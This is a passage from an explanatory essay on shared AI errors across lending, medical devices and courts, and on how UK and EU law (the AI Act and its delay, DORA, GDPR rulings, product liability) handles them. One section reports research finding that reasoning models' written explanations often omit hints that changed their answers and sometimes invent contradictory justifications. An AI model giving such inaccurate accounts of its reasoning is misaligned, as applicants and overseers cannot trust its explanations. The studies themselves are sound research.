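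The letter was only two pages long (Roland, 2026, *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*), so it could not cover everything. Bailey did discuss many firms failing together, and CIR Magazine's *Bailey warns G20 over AI cyber risk to markets* quotes him as telling firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". He was referring to systems that stop working or are compromised by an attack. The FSB's press release on the letter does not mention systems that keep working but give many firms the same wrong answer.

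He also warned that investors' borrowing was interacting with high share prices and the growing investments that AI companies and large technology firms make in one another. This combination could produce a wave of selling even if no AI model placed an order.

### What surveys and supplier lists can reveal

Suppose ten banks use credit models from ten different suppliers, and all ten models miss the debts in the notes to the accounts. The regular survey by the Bank and the FCA would show that the banks use AI in lending, but not that their models share this error, because the banks do not know about it. The Bank could use the survey's fourth edition, which Breeden said would run in 2026, to ask which models and versions firms rely on for important decisions. The answers would reveal where firms use the same model, but not where different models have the same weakness.

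The FPC has listed reports of AI incidents as a possible future source of information, and wants to learn about near misses too. The reports could be more useful if firms described the mistake as well as the system that made it. Somebody has to notice the first mistake, but if two banks then reported that loans had gone bad because of overlooked debts, the Bank would have a reason to check the other eight.

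Kim and colleagues found that language models from different companies often give the same wrong answers, so lists of suppliers could be falsely reassuring. In an October 2025 report on monitoring AI, the Financial Stability Board suggested indicators of how concentrated suppliers are and how easily firms could replace them. Ten banks with ten different suppliers would look safely diverse by such measures, even if their models shared many errors.

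A more detailed list would help somewhat. The Cyber Risk Institute proposed in its consultation response that firms keep an "AI bill of materials", a record of the components and data behind each system. If eight of the ten products ran on one underlying model, the record would show it. It would not show whether two separately built models had learned the same mistake, although common training data might be a clue.

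### Powers over critical suppliers

The UK's Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 lets the Treasury designate a company as a "critical third party" if a failure or disruption of its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank and the FCA can then supervise those services directly. They published their rules in November 2024, and the FPC has suggested that suppliers of AI models could eventually qualify.

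When Breeden replied to MPs in April 2026, the Treasury had not designated anyone and was still gathering evidence. The MPs had found it unclear why the Treasury was being "so slow". In July the FPC stressed the importance of putting the regime into operation.

The EU has moved faster. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. European supervisors use these registers to help decide which suppliers are critical, and can then request information from those suppliers, inspect them and make recommendations. The first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, named 19 companies. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sell access to language models, but no company whose main business is developing the models, such as OpenAI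 or Anthropic.

Both regimes are mainly about keeping services running. The FPC cites the worldwide outage of July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike interrupted banking and payments. Powers to demand tests and recovery plans would be useful if an AI supplier failed in the same way. But resilience tests would not detect a credit model that is always available and misjudges the same borrowers every day. Even a supervisor who checked the accuracy of one supplier's model would have to run the same check on the other nine to discover that they shared its error.

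### Giving every bank the same test

In an ordinary stress test, the Bank of England describes an imaginary recession and large banks estimate how much they would lose. This shows whether they have enough capital for losses they can foresee. But if their models all overlook the same debts, their estimates may all be too low. The Bank can challenge the figures with its own analysis, but this helps only if that analysis does not overlook the same debts.

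The Bank's system-wide exploratory scenario comes closer to what is needed. The Bank asks many kinds of firm how they would respond to one shock, then examines how their actions would affect one another. In the first exercise, it explored how firms forced to reduce their borrowing could all sell together. This kind of exercise could reveal that ten funds would sell the same bonds, regardless of who supplied their models. To test AI, the firms would have to run their actual models on the scenario, because a manager's guess about what a model would do might be wrong. The FPC has raised the possibility of an exercise on AI, but the second exercise, under way in 2026, is about private markets.

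The Bank's simulations of trading agents could also detect shared reactions, provided that they include models from several developers, as Wang and Saxena's did.

The Bank could give every bank's lending model the same past loan applications and compare the answers. European supervisors already do something similar with the models banks use to calculate their capital. Banks assess identical portfolios, and the supervisors look for estimates that differ too much from the rest. A search for shared errors would have to treat agreement as a possible problem too, so supervisors would need loans whose outcomes they already knew. They would also have to keep the cases secret from the companies that train the models, and include enough unusual borrowers for a rare mistake to show up.

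## European law across the three sectors

Bank supervisors, device regulators and market regulators mostly work under rules for their own sector. The European Union also has a law on AI that applies across sectors, the AI Act of 2024. It sorts AI systems by the harm they could do to health, safety or fundamental rights, and puts most of its duties on the providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in a copy of the Act.

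### A judge's assistant, a diagnostic device and a trading model

A language model sold to read civil case files and draft rulings is high-risk under the EU AI Act. Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, includes systems that help judges interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case. The July amendment did not change this entry.

A listed system is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm. It might do a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, or only prepare for someone else's assessment. Software that corrects the spelling in a finished judgment would probably qualify. Software that summarises evidence is harder to classify, because it only does preparatory work but can change the outcome if it leaves out a fact. The provider decides first, and must document its reasons and register the system, but an authority can overrule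 it. These exceptions never apply to a system that profiles people, as the COMPAS score in the Loomis case did.

The Act also treats AI as high-risk if it is itself a product under certain EU safety laws, including the medical device regulation, and the relevant law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. Software that supplies information for a diagnosis generally needs such an assessment. The gout model that might be exempt in the United States would therefore be high-risk in Europe, where device law has no exemption for advice that a doctor can check. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the European Parliament had wanted to leave AI in all such products to the product laws, but the final amendment did this only for machinery.

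Both classifications depend on the use the provider intends. A general chatbot that nobody sells for court or hospital work is not high-risk, even if clerks and doctors use it for that work. An organisation that gives such a chatbot a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties. The original developer would normally have to help with documents and access for testing, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses in advance. In that case, a court could be responsible for a model it can't examine. It is unclear whether one intern using a chatbot for research would count as a change of purpose.

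A model that trades shares is not high-risk under the AI Act. The financial uses in Annex III are assessing a person's creditworthiness and pricing life or health insurance, and trading software is not one of the Act's listed products either. Like every provider and deployer, a trading firm must support its staff's understanding of AI, but its main duties come from MiFID II. The entry on credit covers only "natural persons", so the 30 banks that used one flawed model to assess small firms would mostly fall outside it.

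The European Commission can add uses to Annex III, but only within the eight areas already listed, and only for risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Trading that risks a crash in share prices does not obviously meet either condition, so covering it would probably take new legislation. Leaving trading out had some logic, because trading firms already had detailed rules and a bad trade usually loses money rather than harming anyone's health or liberty.

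### What high-risk status requires

The provider of the court tool must first set up a risk management system. It must identify how the tool could harm litigants, for example by applying the wrong country's law, and test the tool against thresholds fixed in advance. It must repeat this work as evidence comes in from the courts. But the Act limits the work to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the tool's design or technical information. These include errors the provider can correct, such as misreading a statute, but it can do little about the fact that every court in the country has bought the same product.

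The tool must also log events automatically, and the provider and the court must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. An investigator could use these logs to reconstruct how a bad draft came about. But six months is short for errors that take years to discover, such as those revealed when a ruling is reversed on a second appeal or a loan goes bad.

Under the Act's rules on human oversight, overseers must be able to understand the tool's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. The design must also help them "remain aware" of automation bias, and the court must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Awareness may not be enough, since doctors trained in AI still did worse when a model's advice contained planted errors. The Act sets no target for how many mistakes an overseer should catch. It requires two people to confirm a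 result separately only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd.

Under the AI Act, if a high-risk system causes a serious incident, the provider must report it to a national authority within 15 days of learning of it, or 10 days if someone has died. Serious incidents include grave harm to health and breaches of the EU laws that protect fundamental rights. For medical devices, the Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights law, since device law has its own system for reporting injuries. National authorities must pass reports of serious incidents to the Commission, which might notice the same failure in several countries. An infection missed by a medical device would not normally appear in those reports, because it is reported to the device authorities instead.

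The differences between the three systems are largest for the people affected:

| Under the AI Act | Court drafting tool | Diagnostic device | Trading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the person that AI assisted the decision | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Explaining the decision on request | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Assessing effects on fundamental rights before first use | Required | Not required | Not required |
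| Entry in the EU database of AI systems | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Supervisor | Data protection authority or similar body | Usually the device authority | None for high-risk duties |

A litigant can therefore ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were, whereas judges in England generally don't have to disclose the preparatory work behind a judgment. A patient has no such right under the Act, which is odd because a missed infection can do more damage than a lost lawsuit. National medical law may partly fill the gap, since doctors usually have to explain a diagnosis, though not necessarily the software's part in it.

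### Sixteen more months

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026 for listed systems and a year later for systems in products. The amendment, which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas reports that the Commission first proposed that the duties begin once it had confirmed that technical standards were ready. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, chose fixed dates instead.

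The European Parliament and Council explain in the preamble to their *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that compliance was costing more than expected because the standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. A company that tests a drafting tool without a standard may pay for tests that a regulator later rejects. The EU institutions describe the Omnibus as simplification without deregulation, according to *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a notice from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

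The delay in technical standards is a good reason to postpone tests of accuracy, but a poor reason to postpone telling litigants that a court used AI, which requires no such standard. Postponement also leaves people without these protections as the use of AI spreads, and it puts companies that had prepared on time at a disadvantage. The standards may still not be ready by the fixed dates, and legislators would then have to decide again in 2027 whether to postpone the rules.

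If a system is already on the market when its deadline arrives, the AI Act's duties apply only once its design changes significantly. Selling a single unit before the deadline also exempts later sales of the same type and model. A company that sells one diagnostic device in July 2028 could therefore keep selling that model unchanged for years without meeting the Act's requirements, although device law would still apply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

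The exemption gives companies a reason to keep an old design even when a newer model would make fewer mistakes. It may matter less for language models, because a provider that regularly replaces the model in its product would probably soon lose the exemption.

The litigant's right to an explanation has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because legislators did not postpone it. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines them does not apply to listed systems until December 2027. A court would probably conclude that the right has no effect before then.

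### What the Act means by "systemic risk"

Financial supervisors use "systemic risk" to mean a risk that could disrupt a whole market or banking system. The AI Act uses the term for risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models, which companies build into many other products. These risks must be able to affect the EU on a large scale, either through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, rights or society.

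The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can designate other models, partly on the basis of reach. The Act presumes that a model's reach is high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This is one of the few places where the number of organisations using a model has legal consequences.

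Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to provoke failures. They must assess and reduce systemic risks "at Union level" and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. These duties have applied since August 2025, although developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Under a voluntary code of practice, developers examine four risks in particular: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

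If ten hospitals miss the same infection because their devices contain the same model, the error could arguably count as a systemic risk. It harms public health and spreads from one model to many products, much as the definition describes. But the definition also requires the risk to be specific to the model's high capabilities, and weaker models miss infections too. Even if the error does count as a systemic risk, each developer examines only its own model. If different models miss the same infection, no developer has a duty to discover that the models share the error.

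Other parts of the amended Act come close to dealing with correlated use. Providers of high-risk systems must, where relevant, monitor how their systems interact with other AI systems. But two devices in different hospitals can make identical mistakes without interacting. Providers must also report within two days any "widespread infringement" that harms people in several countries. The term covers one unlawful act, or a series by the same operator, so similar errors by ten operators would not qualify.

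The most useful power is in Article 82 of the AI Act, which lets a national authority order changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers health, fundamental rights or another public interest. If an authority found that a drafting tool was giving every court the same wrong answer, it could use this power without proving that the provider had broken a rule. For medical devices, an equivalent procedure in device law may apply instead. Article 82 does not cover trading models.

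The authority would first need a reason to investigate. The EU database could help, because providers must register listed systems there and public bodies must register the ones they use. Anyone could count the courts that use a particular drafting tool. The database may not show that two tools run on the same model, and it won't list the banks that use a credit score, since private deployers don't have to register. But national bank supervisors should pass relevant findings about high-risk systems to the European Central Bank, which could compare them across countries.

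The Act does not require anyone to give the same cases to systems from different providers and compare their errors. The Commission could encourage this without new legislation, since it already has the task of promoting benchmarks for accuracy under the Act. The comparison would need each system's individual answers as well as the total scores, as would the shared benchmarks that the FDA is considering.

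### When a credit score counts as a decision

Data protection law already gives people some of the rights that the AI Act postpones. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to decisions based on health data.

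The word "solely" could make the article easy to avoid. A bank might have an employee click "refuse" whenever a credit score is low and then claim that a person made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a version of this problem in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A person who had been refused a loan asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The agency outlined its method but kept the weights of the factors secret. It also argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision.

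The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that had referred the case said a low score almost always led to a refusal. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would get no explanation. SCHUFA would not owe one because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the score worked.

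The ruling matters for shared errors because it places duties on their common source. If ten banks draw strongly on one agency's score, an applicant whom all ten refuse can challenge the score itself instead of arguing with each bank. The same reasoning might apply to a model's diagnosis or draft ruling if doctors or judges nearly always followed it. But the case was about credit, and a diagnosis that a doctor genuinely reconsiders falls outside Article 22. Criminal courts come under a separate EU directive with a similar rule. Most trades also fall outside Article 22 because they are not decisions about a person.

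### Could a model explain its own decision?

Someone subject to an automated decision under Article 22 is also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on what this requires in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the agency's automated assessment suggested that the customer could not afford it.

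The court decided that the customer could demand a concise and intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither an algorithm alone nor a long description of every step would be enough, because most people could not understand them. Telling the customer how far the result would have changed with different personal data might be enough. An agency that claims a trade secret must show the information to a court or a data protection authority, which then decides how much the customer may see.

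A lender that used a language model could ask it why it had refused a loan and send the applicant the model's answer. The answer would be readable, but it would satisfy the ruling only if it included the facts that had led to the refusal.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how often a model's written reasoning omits something that influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 mentioned it 39% of the time. Both did so less often on harder questions.

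If a lender's model behaved like Claude 3.7 Sonnet, three out of four explanations would omit the fact that changed the decision. But a loan application differs from the test, which planted hints in quiz questions, and newer models have replaced both models tested. The evaluation group METR found in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that models almost always revealed their use of a hint when they had to work through it in writing. The greater danger is therefore a simple fact, such as a postcode, that can influence a model without any visible reasoning.

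*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) describes another test, which used no hints. Models were asked to compare two things and then asked the same question in reverse. A model might argue plausibly that one film came out before another, and then argue just as plausibly for the opposite. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in this way on about 13% of question pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on only 0.04% when it reasoned at length. Better models may therefore invent fewer justifications, but the mismatches that Ren and colleagues found in trading agents suggest that the problem persists.

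People's explanations have the same weakness. The judges in the war-crimes experiment never mentioned the sympathy that had influenced them. But a lender can rerun a model on a slightly different application, which is impossible with a judge who remembers the case.

This is also the most promising way to meet the court's standard. Suppose an applicant has missed two payments and the model refuses them in 19 of 20 runs. It refuses in only 3 of 20 when the missed payments are removed from the application, and still in 19 when the postcode is changed instead. The lender can then truthfully tell the applicant, without relying on the model's own account, that the missed payments made the difference and the postcode apparently did not.

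Changing one fact at a time to explain a refusal can miss facts that matter only in combination. The lender also needs the version of the model that made the decision, which the supplier may have retired. An explanation of one refusal can't show whether other banks' models make the same mistake, but consumer groups could look for shared mistakes by collecting explanations from many applicants.

### Who pays when a shared error injures people

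For physical injuries, the main change is the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer is liable for the harm a defective product causes, even if it took reasonable care. The 1985 directive did not mention software, and lawyers disagreed about whether software counted as a product. The new directive expressly covers software, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a business.

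Suppose the gout model misses an infection in a joint and the patient loses the use of that joint. The patient must normally prove that the software was defective, that there was an injury, and that the defect caused it. One wrong diagnosis does not prove a defect, because nobody can expect a diagnostic tool to be right every time. The patient would probably have to show that the model regularly misses such infections, and the manufacturer holds most of the evidence for that.

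The directive makes this easier to prove. Once the patient presents a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to comply. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

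The AI Act's postponement weakens one of them. The Act's rules on risk management and accuracy won't apply to device makers until August 2028, so until then a patient whose claim relies on the breach of a safety rule will have to find that rule in device law.

Unless national law excludes it, manufacturers also have a defence if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. In a 1997 case under the old directive, the Court of Justice held that the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not what the industry normally does. If courts keep this approach, the fact that every competing model missed the same infections will protect a European manufacturer less than a shared mistake might protect an American doctor, whom courts compare with other doctors.

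Under the new rules, the maker of a defective component, which can be software, can also be liable along with the manufacturer of the finished product. If ten devices contain the same flawed language model, its developer could face claims from patients harmed by any of them. Another directive lets approved consumer organisations sue on behalf of many people, and the EU has added the AI Act to the laws they can enforce this way. Developers therefore have a financial reason to look for errors across their customers' products, even though no regulator requires this.

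The Product Liability Directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property or data, but not purely financial losses. An investor who loses money through a model's mistaken trade can't claim compensation under it, and neither can a litigant who loses a case because of a model's draft. The litigant's main remedy is an appeal.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped with some of the remaining claims, those brought under national rules that require proof of fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's breach of duty caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

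The loss matters most for people whose harm is financial. If several banks refuse a borrower because of the same faulty model, the borrower can seek compensation under the GDPR if someone has broken that law. Otherwise the borrower must prove fault under national law, and may have to do so against each bank separately.
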